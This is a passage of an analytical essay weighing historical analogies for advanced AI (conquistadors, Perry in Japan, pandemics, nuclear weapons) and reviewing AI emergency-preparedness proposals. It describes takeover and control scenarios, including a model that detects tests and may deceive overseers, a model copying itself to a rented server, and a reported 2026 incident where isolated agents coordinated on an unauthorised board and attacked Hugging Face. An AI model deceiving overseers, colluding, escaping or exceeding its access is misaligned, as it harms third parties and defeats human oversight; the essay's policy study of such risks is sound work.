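Local allies raise a different problem. In the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spanish troops and between 80,000 and 200,000 Indigenous warriors, so at most about one attacker in eighty was Spanish. Many of the allies came from cities that resented Aztec rule. Saying that a large coalition overthrew the Aztecs, and that its smallest member later betrayed the rest, is at least as accurate as saying that the Spanish conquered them. Kokotajlo accepts these facts and argues that they support his view, since he thinks diplomacy won the war. He then needs to explain why the Spanish came to dominate the coalition,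 and he is less sure about that. He says that cunning was only part of the reason, and he suggested to one reader that disease may also have helped.

The thought experiment about 500 local warriors has a similar gap. They would have lacked Cortés's experience, but they would also have had a place in the region's existing feuds and couldn't have claimed to speak for a distant king. Kokotajlo himself thinks this claim may have been crucial in getting the Spanish an audience. If being an outsider mattered more than being cunning, the conquests are weaker evidence of what a clever AI could do.

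Some critics also think the technological gap was much wider than he allows. Horses, steel armour and gunpowder were new to the Aztecs and Incas, who had little time to learn how to stop a cavalry charge. If these critics are right, the American cases show only that a large technological advantage can enable conquest, and few people doubted that already.

Selection is another problem, because anyone who looks for successful conquerors will find some. Kokotajlo denies cherry-picking. He argues that his three men came from one small region within a few decades, and that the Aztec and Inca empires were the two largest in the Americas. He also says he had never heard of Afonso until he predicted that a third case must exist and went looking for one. That is better than picking convenient examples, but he was still searching for a success. Such a search would miss failures like that of Pánfilo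 de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés. In 1528 Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, only four of whom reached Mexico.

One genuine success is enough to refute the claim that small forces can never conquer large empires, and failures such as Narváez's don't change that. Estimating how likely such a conquest is would require a list of all the attempts. Kokotajlo mostly argues only that such conquests are possible, but a government deciding how much to spend on preparing for an AI takeover needs an estimate of likelihood.

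### Perry in Edo Bay

Michael Michaud, a retired American diplomat who has worked on SETI policy, prefers the example of the American expedition to Japan. He uses it to ask what would happen if aliens were only about a century ahead of us, whereas most discussions of alien contact assume they would be vastly more advanced.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry brought four ships to the entrance of Edo Bay to force Japan to open its ports to American trade. The Dutch, who had a trading post at Nagasaki, had warned the Japanese that he was coming. Their warning resembled the one in Russell's alien email, but it came from a more reliable sender. Japan still kept to its 220-year-old policy of excluding foreigners. The Americans saw through a telescope that some of the forts on the headlands were unfinished and had screens stretched in front of them.

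Perry fired blanks from his 73 guns, sent a ship towards the capital, and refused to deal with junior officials. He returned in February 1854 with ten ships and 1,600 men, and after a month of negotiation and no battle, the United States and Japan signed their first convention. Michaud concludes that a shared language will be hard to find (the Americans and Japanese had to talk through Dutch interpreters), that a meeting between technologically unequal societies need not end in war, and that the weaker party can use ritual and symbols to insist on being treated as an equal.

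Michaud's account ends with the convention. Over the following decades, Japan kept its independence and reformed. Isegoria's *Meiji Japan's borrowing from the West was massive, conscious, and planned* (2019) reproduces a passage from Jared Diamond's book *Upheaval* that describes how the Japanese modelled their navy on Britain's and their army on Germany's, brought in foreign teachers, and had two German scholars help write a constitution. Japan defeated Russia in the war of 1904–05. The shogun's government, which had negotiated with Perry, fell in 1868, before any of this happened.

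Perry wanted ports and trade from Japan, while Cortés wanted an empire in Mexico. This difference may explain most of why Japan fared better, so it would be wrong to credit better preparation. For AI, the equivalent question is what goals an advanced system would pursue. Neither encounter provides evidence about that, so a writer who chooses one of them as the analogy has already assumed an answer.

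### What the encounters would recommend

Each encounter exposed a weakness that a planner could try to remove. The last column applies the lesson to AI.

| Encounter | What the newcomers exploited | Preparation it suggests for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cortés in Mexico | Cities that resented Aztec rule and would join an outsider | Agreements between rival states and companies not to hand power to an AI system in order to beat each other |
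| Pizarro in Peru | An empire that hesitated to fight once he held its emperor | Authority spread widely enough that nobody can seize it by controlling one leader or one computer system |
| Afonso in the Indian Ocean | A few ports through which much of the trade passed | Protection for the few facilities on which much else depends, such as large data centres and payment networks |
| Perry in Japan | Weak coastal defences, despite a warning | Specialists who follow the technology, and a government that can act on what they report |

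These are sensible ideas, but the first three rows do poorly on the first of the three checks, whether the preparation helped in the source case. None of the three conquests is an example of the remedy working. The conquests are evidence of weaknesses, and the remedies are guesses about what would have fixed them. The Aztecs did try something like the first remedy after Cortés fled their capital in 1520, when they proposed an alliance against the Spanish to their old enemies the Tlaxcalans, who refused.

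One reader of Michaud's essay recalled that by the nineteenth century Japan had an agency for tracking Western military and political developments, which sounds like an expert team. Neither the agency nor the Dutch warning kept Perry out. Most of the borrowing that strengthened Japan came after he arrived, and Japan had time for it because he wanted a treaty and then went home. Institutions could do the same with AI only if the systems that force them to reform are weak or friendly enough to leave them time.

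A reader of Kokotajlo's essay asked why small, capable groups don't take over weak countries all the time today, and suggested as a possible answer that international law or a leading power would punish them. The Aztecs had no such protector. If the reader's answer is right, a takeover that began in one country could still meet resistance from others, which would be a reason for governments to agree in advance on how they would respond.

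### Denning on convenient histories

Kathryn Denning, an anthropologist at York University in Toronto, has spent years studying how SETI researchers use the past. In *The History of Contact on Earth* (2010), she asked whether historical encounters provide useful data about contact or are "merely illustrations, suitable only for rhetorical emphasis". Her 2013 chapter on analogy and prediction is titled *Impossible Predictions of the Unprecedented*.

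She made much of this argument earlier, in *Ten Thousand Revolutions* (2006). SETI scientists, she says, are more likely than humanities scholars to rely on a single cultural analogy instead of comparing many cultures. Some writers seem to start with a hypothesis about where history is going, choose the events that fit, dismiss the others as noise, and present the result as proof. Historians also contest most of the histories used, and the versions most people know are too simplified to be strictly accurate. Even when a pattern is real, we can't tell whether it will continue unless we know the mechanism behind it.

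Accounts of the meeting of the Aztecs and the Spanish, which Denning uses as an example, show how such errors spread. A commenter on Michaud's essay claims that Cortés succeeded because the Aztecs took him for a returning god and hesitated, and concludes that "He who hesitates is lost." Kokotajlo reports that most historians now reject the story. Better sources can also be biased, because the conquistadors wrote many of them. Gardiner, in *The Aztec Empire*, notes that they presented their conquest as a just war and the local people as childlike. An explanation that relies on Spanish cunning and local misjudgement may therefore have come from the conquistadors themselves.

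Denning's criticism applies to some writing about AI. She examines plots of history that three writers used to forecast humanity's future, and one of the three is Ray Kurzweil, who wrote *The Singularity Is Near*. She suspects that some of these plots began with a hypothesis and examples chosen to fit it, but she doesn't say which ones. Her criticism partly applies to Kokotajlo, who drew his cases from one region and period and read histories of the conquests only after publishing his conclusion. He says the histories did not change his conclusion. But his claim that such conquests are possible doesn't depend on a general law of history.

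Denning's criticism of historical analogies has less force against arguments about AI in one respect, because researchers can examine AI systems themselves and so have less need of such analogies. Hickman and Boatright defend the analogies by arguing that encounters on Earth are the only empirical information we have about the risks of alien contact, though they concede that none of these encounters involved two unrelated intelligent species. Her criticism has more force against AI arguments in another respect. Denning tolerates bold conjectures in SETI because the search may eventually test them, but nobody wants to test a theory of AI takeover by waiting to see whether one happens.

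A report from workshops that NASA sponsored in 1991–92 warned against relying on historical analogies and noted that many human contacts had benefited both sides, according to *Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (2022). NASA's *Archaeology, anthropology and interstellar communication* records advice to study how ideas pass between cultures rather than physical encounters. *Consequences of Success in SETI* uses the example of Greek science reaching medieval Europe through the Arabs. Language models also bring ideas and not soldiers, at least so far, so anyone who started from the medieval case would probably plan for translators and universities before defences. Douglas Vakoch, who edited the book containing Denning's 2013 chapter, finds no consensus on what makes a good analogy about extraterrestrial life. His preface to that book, *Astrobiology, History, and Society*,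 adds that the first analogy to come to mind isn't always the most useful.

### Colonisation as a parable

Some scholars object to the way these stories treat colonised people. In *Visions of Human Futures in Space and SETI* (2017), the astronomer Jason Wright and the anthropologist Michael Oman-Reagan examine a 1975 argument that aliens would have colonised the galaxy "as we have explored and colonized the Earth." They point out that this "we" includes the colonisers and leaves out everyone they colonised, and they recommend against calling space settlements "colonies". They also criticise the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke for likening future space settlers, in 1962, to the educated passengers of the *Mayflower* without mentioning the Wampanoag, who taught those passengers to farm and hunt local foods.

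AI writers usually reverse the roles, so that "we" are the Aztecs. This avoids celebrating the conquest, and Kokotajlo says that by "successful" he means only that the conquistadors achieved their goals. But the analogy still reduces the Aztecs to a warning for someone else. It also tends to leave out the Tlaxcalans, who sheltered Cortés after his retreat and joined him for reasons of their own. Their choice is perhaps the most useful part of the story for anyone worried about people siding with an AI system against their rivals.

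Hickman and Boatright think the greater danger is making the history sound too mild. They report Denning's suggestion that people may come to see these encounters less negatively because they produced vibrant hybrid societies. They reply that no Guanches (the first inhabitants of the Canary Islands) or Tasmanians are left to dispute it. They are right that a vibrant later culture doesn't make up for the deaths. But thousands of Aboriginal Tasmanians are alive today, and they have had to argue for decades against the story that their people died out.

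## What follows if advanced AI is like a pandemic?

Governments have been through several pandemics and maintain permanent institutions to deal with them, so this comparison can draw on experience, unlike the one with an alien fleet. Writers use it to make three arguments, and someone can accept any one of them and reject the other two. The first is that exponential growth looks harmless until late, so anyone who waits for visible harm will act too late. The second is that institutions ignored good warnings before COVID-19 and may do the same with AI. The third is that governments could prepare for AI with measures borrowed from public health, such as surveillance, reporting duties and emergency offices.

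### The February 2020 comparison

Matt Shumer (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, asked readers to think back to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and stockpiling toilet paper seemed a little odd, and to remember that the world changed within about three weeks. Shumer, who runs an AI start-up, believes we are now in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than Covid. His evidence comes largely from his own job, where he describes an app in plain English, leaves for four hours, and returns to find it written and tested. The longer original, *Something Big Is Happening*, also cites METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, and gives a doubling time for that length of roughly four to seven months. The essay drew more than 80 million views, according to The Free Press' *Are we at an AI precipice*.

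People who warn about exponential growth have the arithmetic right. Kucharski's *Exponentially counterintuitive* gives the rule of thumb that ten doublings make something about a thousand times larger. So if an outbreak doubles every week and reaches a whole town in week 20, only about one resident in a thousand has caught it by week 10. Someone who judges by how many neighbours are sick will notice almost nothing for the first ten weeks. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Empiricists vs extrapolators* calls this failure "exponential blindness" and attributes it to people who repeatedly underestimate AI progress.

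Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, objects that infections followed a logistic curve, which starts like an exponential and flattens as the virus runs out of people to infect. The growth rate in such a curve is r(1 − N/K), where r is the initial rate, N the number infected and K the ceiling. While N is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1, so early data look exponential and give little information about the ceiling. This objection doesn't weaken the alarm much, because a pandemic that levels off after a billion infections has still caused great harm. Coogan's stronger point is that it made sense to warn everyone about Covid because anyone could catch it, whereas coding agents affect programmers long before surgeons, whose patients still want them to operate.

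Pavón adds in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay* that the virus spread regardless of human institutions, while AI reaches people through markets, procurement cycles and liability rules. This is a good reason to doubt that AI will empty offices in three weeks, but a weaker reason to dismiss dangers that bypass those institutions, such as the theft of a powerful model.

Shumer also chose February 2020 with hindsight. People remember that month because the virus went on to spread everywhere, but swine flu and Ebola also caused alarm without closing most of the world's offices. People call both correct and mistaken warnings overblown, so that reaction doesn't show whether a warning is correct. In *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, Read treats the comparison as the latest fashion among AI enthusiasts, who a year earlier were talking about AGI instead. He suggests deindustrialisation or the internet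 as better precedents, since both changed society over decades and their clearest effects were social and political. A government that agreed with Read would need good long-run statistics more than an emergency plan.

Shumer's essay uses the pandemic to convey urgency, but its advice is for individuals. He tells readers to pay for the best AI model, practise with it for an hour a day, save money and avoid new debt. He adds that the advantage of being early disappears once everyone catches up. Public health mostly works the other way round, because a vaccine or a mask protects a person better when the neighbours use one too.

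Neil Chilson and Kevin Frazier, who both work on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, agree that something big is happening but dislike the pandemic framing. In *Something big is happening in AI, but that's the only thing Matt Shumer got right* (2026), they argue that opening with a disease that killed millions is bound to cause fear, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict AI. They also think people's panicked behaviour during Covid was badly calibrated to Covid itself. They would rather see laws that protect a "right to compute", as Montana's does, and a tax credit for training workers. Their complaint is about the comparison's political effects, so it could be fair even if AI were growing like an epidemic.

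### Krakovna's forecast about institutions

In the first months of the coronavirus pandemic, the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna used it to predict how institutions would handle AI. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* (Krakovna, 2020) considers a scenario in which AI develops gradually, which many people find reassuring. It uses the researcher Paul Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff, in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff would be fast by ordinary standards.

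A slow takeoff should give institutions experience with weaker systems, warning signs, and time to agree that there is a problem. Krakovna argues that institutions had all of these with COVID-19 and that most institutions wasted them. They had experience with SARS, but its lessons didn't carry over well to a virus that people could spread without symptoms. Western governments had at least a month of warning while the epidemic spread in China, and most didn't use it to buy protective equipment or build up testing. Many people were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March 2020, so any government that acted in time had to act before there was a consensus and risk looking hysterical.

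She expects the same with AI, where dismissing the risk will seem prudent and calling for early action will seem like panic. People may also respond to each new advance by saying it isn't real AI. She concludes that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve before general AI arrives.

Readers of the post raised several differences between AI and pandemics. One reader pointed out that most institutions took about two months to act on COVID-19, which was too slow for a virus but would be quick enough for AI if decisions could take years. He conceded that a gradual process might never produce the sense of crisis that made governments act in March 2020. He also argued that the world has to respond to outbreaks because it can't prevent every new disease, whereas AI developers can study failures in weaker systems and avoid building a dangerous one. Krakovna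 replied that people can prevent some pandemics too, by reducing contact with wild animals and tightening laboratory safety.

The same reader suggested that COVID-19 was hard because it brought new problems, such as broken supply chains, while the causes of misbehaviour in AI systems would stay much the same as the systems improved. He conceded that his point was undercut when another reader replied that governments had failed at problems they already understood. A third reader thought the pandemic was more like a fast takeoff, because a virus appears suddenly, while AI that developed gradually would do a lot of visible work before it became dangerous. Krakovna partly agreed, and now compared the response during 2020 to a takeoff lasting months and the poor preparation before 2020 to a slow one. She still doubted that visible AI would lead to agreement, because someone with a harmless household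 robot might take it as proof that the worries were overblown.

The forecast seems most useful as a warning against assuming that time alone will help. It is weaker as a prediction of failure, partly because pandemic responses varied so much between countries, with New Zealand and Singapore doing far better than most. That variation may be less reassuring for AI, since New Zealand could close its border to keep out a virus, but a careful company has no similar way to shut out a rival's system.

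A later comment under the post added mixed evidence from new variants of the virus. The UK delayed its lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians didn't want to cancel Christmas, although they knew that early lockdowns worked better. But governments generally responded faster to Omicron than they had to the original virus. Institutions may therefore learn from repetition, at least when the new warning resembles the last one.

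### What AI planners borrow from public health

Most of the detailed borrowing from pandemics is in three papers. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines the US federal government. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) covers coordination among companies, infrastructure operators and states. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the London institute Chatham House, discusses what governments could build after an AI crisis.

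| Part of public health | AI version | Who proposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | Regular interviews with developers' staff, auditors inside the companies, a hotline for warnings | Wasil and colleagues |
| Reporting duties | Prompt reports to government of dangerous capabilities and failures | Wasil and colleagues; Wilkinson and colleagues favour trusted channels for sharing information |
| Declared emergency | Triggers, agreed in advance, that activate plans and emergency powers | Wasil and colleagues; Wilkinson and colleagues |
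| Exercises | Emergency drills and tabletop exercises | Wasil and colleagues; Mengesha |
| Stockpiles | Shutdown protocols, circuit breakers, ways to distribute patches, draft treaties | Wilkinson and colleagues |
| Standing coordinators | A federal AI emergency office; a public registry of response plans; AI safety institutes with a crisis mandate | Wasil and colleagues; Mengesha; Wilkinson and colleagues |

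The analogy is weakest in the stockpile row. A warehouse of masks is useful against many respiratory diseases, including new ones, but a shutdown protocol helps only if whoever controls the computers running the model is willing to carry it out.

### Three emergencies for Washington

Wasil and colleagues present their scenarios as plausible enough to plan for, not as likely. In the first, a company uses an AI system to make its own AI research two or three times faster, and the next model makes it about ten times faster. Tests suggest that the new model can recognise when it is being tested and may soon be able to deceive the people who oversee it. The safety team asks for a pause, but the leadership refuses because a less careful rival might catch up. Within days or months, nobody at the company understands the system well enough to control it. Some employees worry throughout but don't know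 whom in government to call.

In the second scenario, a developer does pause, but a foreign state steals the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), probably with an insider's help. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights after adding safeguards against questions about biological weapons, and a few months later someone finds a cheap way around them.

Wasil and colleagues then ask whether the government would detect each threat, alert senior officials, and respond. In 2024 the main reporting rule was an executive order that required developers to share the results of safety tests. It did not cover a dangerous capability that an engineer noticed by chance outside those tests. (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A September 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state.) Even if the government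 received a report, a junior official might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why a model that is good at AI research threatens national security.

If officials did recognise the first scenario in time, the paper's advice would be to halt development, secure the weights and convene experts within 48 hours. The paper has much less advice for stolen or published weights, because nobody can recall them. It therefore recommends protecting weights before dangerous models exist.

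Besides the measures in the table, the paper's ten recommendations include training officials to recognise AI threats, dividing responsibilities among agencies, and setting up fast communication with other countries. The proposed emergency office is the clearest borrowing from public health. It is modelled on the White House's Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy, which tracks biological threats, checks that federal plans exist and keeps the president informed. Britain borrowed from its Vaccine Taskforce in a similar way. But the idea of using auditors comes from nuclear safety, where inspectors work permanently at power plants, and the idea of interviews comes from nuclear safety and aviation. Both are ways to find out what a company knows, and pandemics offered no model for them because a virus has no staff to interview.

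### Why companies and states underinvest in response

AI companies already publish safety policies with triggers for stricter safeguards, but Mengesha argues that these policies focus on preventing harm and leave open what everyone should do if prevention fails. This is partly because a developer that pays for standby staff or slows a release bears the cost of making everyone a little safer, so each would prefer that others do it. Firms also prefer vague plans, which preserve their bargaining power with regulators and competitors. A precise trigger can cause false alarms, which create pressure to relax it. Rival states similarly don't want to reveal their capabilities or weaknesses to each other.

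Uncertainty makes cooperation even harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players could avert a climate catastrophe only if their combined contributions passed a threshold. When players didn't know where the threshold was, contributions collapsed, even though the players understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Each player had less reason to contribute because they were less able to count on the others to contribute enough.

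Mengesha proposes precommitment, in which actors announce before a crisis what they will do in it. A public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry. An independent panel would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps.

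Suppose a model copies itself to a rented server. The developer plans to ask the cloud provider to cut the server off, but the provider plans to wait for a government order, and the government plans to wait for the developer's assessment. Each plan is reasonable on its own, but the server keeps running because each party is relying on another to act first. If all three had filed their plans, someone could have noticed the problem months earlier.

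To get companies to follow the plans they file, Mengesha proposes bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger. The paper also proposes rewards, such as access to public computing, for companies with better plans. It suggests that transparency may be enough without legal commitment, but this is hard to reconcile with the bonds, because somebody needs the legal power to keep the money. A purely voluntary registry would therefore lose its strongest incentive. Mengesha acknowledges that organisations might file plans they can't carry out, and that a full registry could create false confidence.

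Public health has the same weakness. The International Health Regulations, a treaty, require states to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing an event as a possible international emergency. Mengesha admires how this deadline gives everyone the same information early, but notes that states have less capacity than they promised. Mengesha sees this as a reason to start practising now. It is also a reason to judge an AI registry by its drills rather than by the number of plans in it.

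### Rules written after a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that countries will agree to binding international rules in calm times. The United States sees no reason to restrain its AI industry by treaty when it can regulate at home. China can't accept inspections that would give outsiders access to model weights. Middle powers worry about losing access to the technology. A crisis could change this by speeding up decisions and weakening vetoes. They cite as precedents the nuclear safety norms that followed Chernobyl, the bank rules that followed the financial crisis of 2007–08, and the stronger national cyber authorities that followed the WannaCry attacks of 2017.

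They recommend preparing before a crisis, because their case studies suggest that reform afterwards goes best when institutions, expertise and monitoring already exist. They want governments to have draft treaties ready, give AI safety institutes formal powers in a crisis, invest in tools for shutting models down, and open diplomatic back-channels. Governments and companies that prepare will help write the rules that the others have to follow.

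COVID-19 fits this argument poorly, and the paper treats it as a cautionary tale. It killed millions, yet the global response was disjointed. The World Health Organization and its regulations already existed in 2020, so existing institutions may help but are clearly not enough. The other precedents have the same selection problem as Kokotajlo's conquistadors, because they are all crises that led to new rules.

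### Two incidents in 2026

The surveillance and reporting parts of the template had a small real-world test in the summer of 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and Fortune's coverage in August and September describe the sequence of events.

| Date | Event | Days since the attack began |
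|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 0–2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 5 |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its own agents were probably responsible, and moves to contain them | 9 |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups, METR and Redwood, publish reports | 46 |

The victim went public four days before OpenAI found that it was the likely source. This delay is a problem for the plan to rely on interviews and hotlines. Wasil and colleagues expect a company's researchers to be among the first to see a danger, but OpenAI took nine days to identify its own agents, so an interviewer who visited in the first week might have learned nothing. A duty to report within 24 hours of discovery wouldn't have helped either, because OpenAI didn't make the discovery until 20 July.

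OpenAI's systems did hold the evidence. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Automated monitoring of that traffic, or an auditor with access to it, might have raised the alarm during the attack. Public health has a partial equivalent in laboratories that test sewage for viruses before patients reach a doctor. Hugging Face was more like the clinic that sees the first patient, which suggests a warning system should also take reports from victims and send them quickly to every developer whose systems might be responsible.

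Reporting was far slower in the second incident. The access to Australia's Medicare portal took place in June, but the report didn't reach the Australian government until September. A 24-hour reporting rule would have shortened only the part of that delay that came after someone discovered the access. If nobody noticed it until September, the remedy is better monitoring, as in the Hugging Face case, but if somebody knew in June, the remedy is a legal duty to tell the affected government, with penalties for failing to do so.

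Neither incident tests the part of the template that covers response. Both were discovered, so we can't infer from them how many similar incidents have gone undetected.

### Where AI differs from a pathogen

The three checks are whether the preparation helped, why it helped, and whether the same reason holds for AI. Pandemic plans have a mixed record, so the first check has to be applied to each measure separately. The properties of pathogens that matter most here are that they don't plan, they recur, and they have no owner.

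A virus can spread before symptoms appear and evolve to escape immunity, but it can't recognise a test and change its behaviour in response. Disease surveillance depends on this. The model in the first scenario can recognise a test, so good results would be weaker evidence. Surveillance of AI therefore needs evidence that a system can't easily alter, such as network records stored elsewhere or reports from victims. People obstructed the response to COVID-19 of their own accord, but one reader of Krakovna's post worried that a dangerous AI system could find human allies who would obstruct the response to it.

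Pathogens also return often enough to provide base rates. Influenza pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009, and smaller outbreaks are far more common, so a health ministry can estimate how often it will need its masks. It can also define a case and count cases. Mengesha points out that AI harms often have no such boundaries, as when a cyberattack disables the safety systems of a biology laboratory. Nobody has a base rate for losing control of an advanced AI system, and the breaches of 2026 can only help estimate how often breaches occur. Without such a rate, it is hard to decide how large an AI stockpile or a standing staff should be. A contact list or an annual drill is cheap enough to justify without knowing the odds.

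Advanced AI is easier to govern than a virus, at least at first, because it has an owner. Governments can inspect or fine an AI developer, which keeps records and can switch its model off, but they can't do this with a virus or an alien fleet. The developer also has commercial reasons to keep quiet about problems, as some governments have had when an outbreak threatened trade and tourism. Wasil and colleagues' plan therefore takes the idea of inspectors from the nuclear industry.

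The advantage lasts only while the developer controls the model. Once someone steals or publishes the weights, copies can spread across borders, no single owner can withdraw them, and governments can only try to limit the harm. The pandemic comparison fits this situation best, and Wasil and colleagues have the fewest remedies for it.

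## What follows if advanced AI is like nuclear weapons?

The nuclear comparison offers more material than the other two. Physicists warned about the bomb before anyone could build one, the United States proposed handing atomic energy to an international authority, and governments later set up inspectorates, treaties and emergency teams that still operate. Many scholars have searched this history for lessons about AI, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of their works.

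### Can the analogy fail?

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and reports, then followed up their references. She included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. She left out those that mentioned the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, and those that made no recommendations for AI. The 43 works cover four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, rivalry between states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within one country.

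Critics of the analogy say AI differs too much from a bomb because it has uses across the whole economy, private companies develop it, and software is hard to detect. Hatz accepts the differences but argues that much of the analogy's value doesn't depend on similarity. People can take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history and learn from it which policies won't work. It also makes bold proposals respectable, because statesmen once discussed equally bold ones.

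As stated, this defence could excuse almost any comparison, because Hatz counts it as a lesson whether or not a nuclear policy suits AI. Her selection rules may add to the problem, since the review might have left out a scholar who studied nuclear history, found nothing useful for AI and so made no recommendation. The source of a negative lesson also matters. Nuclear history prompts us to ask whether inspectors could find a hidden AI model with a radiation detector, but we know they can't because we know something about software.

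The uses Hatz describes can still fail, each by its own standard. A borrowed concept fails when it carries an assumption that is false of AI. A warning drawn from a failed nuclear policy fails when AI lacks whatever made that policy fail. A bold precedent is harder to refute, because it is used only to show that people once took an idea seriously, but it can still lead officials to waste time on a proposal with no prospects.

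### What Szilárd's warnings achieved

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, the splitting of atomic nuclei that makes a bomb possible. According to the historian Spencer Weart, only Szilárd concentrated on the problems of nuclear energy and secrecy during those years. People worried about AI cite him as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and acted in time. Katja Grace checked this story in a study published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. MIRI's *New report* (2015) lists her main conclusions, which are mixed.

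Szilárd correctly foresaw that a chain reaction could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and that such bombs could matter in the conflict with Germany. He was less successful in acting on these predictions. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction, either to hide it or to interest the military, but the patent did neither.

Szilárd's campaign for secrecy went better for a while. According to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, news of fission broke in January 1939, but a bad cold delayed Szilárd in asking other physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions. Within about a week, three of them had independently thought of chain reactions. Szilárd restrained one of the three, Enrico Fermi, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published in March and April. A week after the second article, German officials held a secret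 meeting on fission. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication led several powers to start nuclear programmes.

Szilárd also warned President Roosevelt, in a letter with Albert Einstein that reached him in 1939, and Roosevelt set up an advisory committee on uranium. Grace finds no sign that this committee caused the later acceleration of the American programme. Ord calls it badly run and poorly funded, and puts American spending at $15 million in the three years before the major commitment and $1.8 billion in the three years after. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist, did much to bring about the acceleration. He flew over from Britain to find out why nobody had responded to a British report on the bomb, and discovered that the committee's head had filed the report without showing it to the scientists. So the warning produced an expert team, but for a time that team held up the response.

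The physicists were right that an atomic bomb could be built, but they overestimated Germany's progress towards one. Germany decided in 1942 not to attempt a programme on the American scale, and Grace notes that it ended up far behind for reasons mostly unrelated to Szilárd. A warning about AI could likewise be right about what the technology can do but wrong about how close a rival is to having it.

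### Ord on spies and lead time

Ord draws his main lesson about secrecy from Soviet espionage. Soviet agents had a summary of the British programme's findings in September 1941, about when American scientists saw them, and a very detailed description of the plutonium bomb by October 1945. Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough.

Ord uses this to argue against a proposal to develop more powerful AI first and work out safety and control just before it reaches general intelligence. The proposal assumes that the leading group will be far enough ahead to stop and do the safety work. If ideas leak as fast from an AI company as they did from Los Alamos, the wartime laboratory that designed the bomb, rivals will be close behind and the leader will have almost no time for that work. Ord therefore wants safety research to proceed alongside the work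 of making AI more powerful. He acknowledges that only the Soviets spied so successfully, perhaps because they could recruit from communist circles abroad, but guesses that spying will keep working well.

His own dates complicate the argument. The United States tested a fission bomb in 1945, and the Soviet Union took about four more years, until 1949, even though it had the design. The Soviets were short of uranium, and the uranium they captured in Germany brought forward their first plutonium reactor by about a year. Knowing how to build something helps a rival much less when materials and factories are the bottleneck.

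Whether an AI developer would have a similar lead depends on what a spy steals. A spy who steals a training method still needs the computers to use it, but one who copies a finished model's weights has something closer to the bomb itself. In that case, Ord has more reason to worry than his nuclear evidence suggests.

The bombing of Hiroshima showed the world that an atomic bomb could be built. Governments had hesitated to spend heavily on something that might not work, and the Soviet Union scaled up its programme once it knew the bomb did. Similarly, a company that demonstrates a new AI capability shows its competitors that money spent pursuing it won't be wasted, even if the company publishes no details.

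### Acheson, Lilienthal and Baruch

In early 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, advised by Robert Oppenheimer, drew up an American plan for the international control of atomic energy. According to *The Race to Nonproliferation* (Summerscales, 2026), a history published by Los Alamos, an Atomic Development Authority would own and control uranium and thorium mining worldwide, oversee nuclear research and production, inspect for secret weapons programmes, and license countries to use nuclear energy peacefully. It would also do advanced research, because an agency that only policed others wouldn't know enough to recognise a new threat. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI, since evaluators who have never built an advanced model may not know what to test for.

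The financier Bernard Baruch changed the plan before presenting it to the United Nations in June 1946. He added sanctions that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, and under his version the United States would begin destroying its bombs only once international control was in place. The Soviet Union replied with the Gromyko Plan, which put disarmament before international control. Neither side would accept an order that left it exposed. Oppenheimer later called Baruch's version "a negotiating position, not a basis for agreement."

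Zaidi and Dafoe draw nine lessons from the years around the plan in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). Radical proposals can become official policy in the right circumstances, and sceptics who think mainly about national power may be crucial to getting them adopted. Support for them can also be cynical or brief. Policymaking looked more like muddling through than grand strategy, and poor information and domestic politics affected the result.

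People who want an AI treaty interpret the Baruch Plan's failure differently. Guerreschi runs a Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which lobbies figures close to President Trump for an American-Chinese treaty and hopes a better way of negotiating will succeed. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty, but cites the later SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their strategic weapons, as a reason for hope. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a powerful monopoly. Benjamin Boudreaux, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, concludes that rivals won't accept a plan that locks in one country's technological lead.

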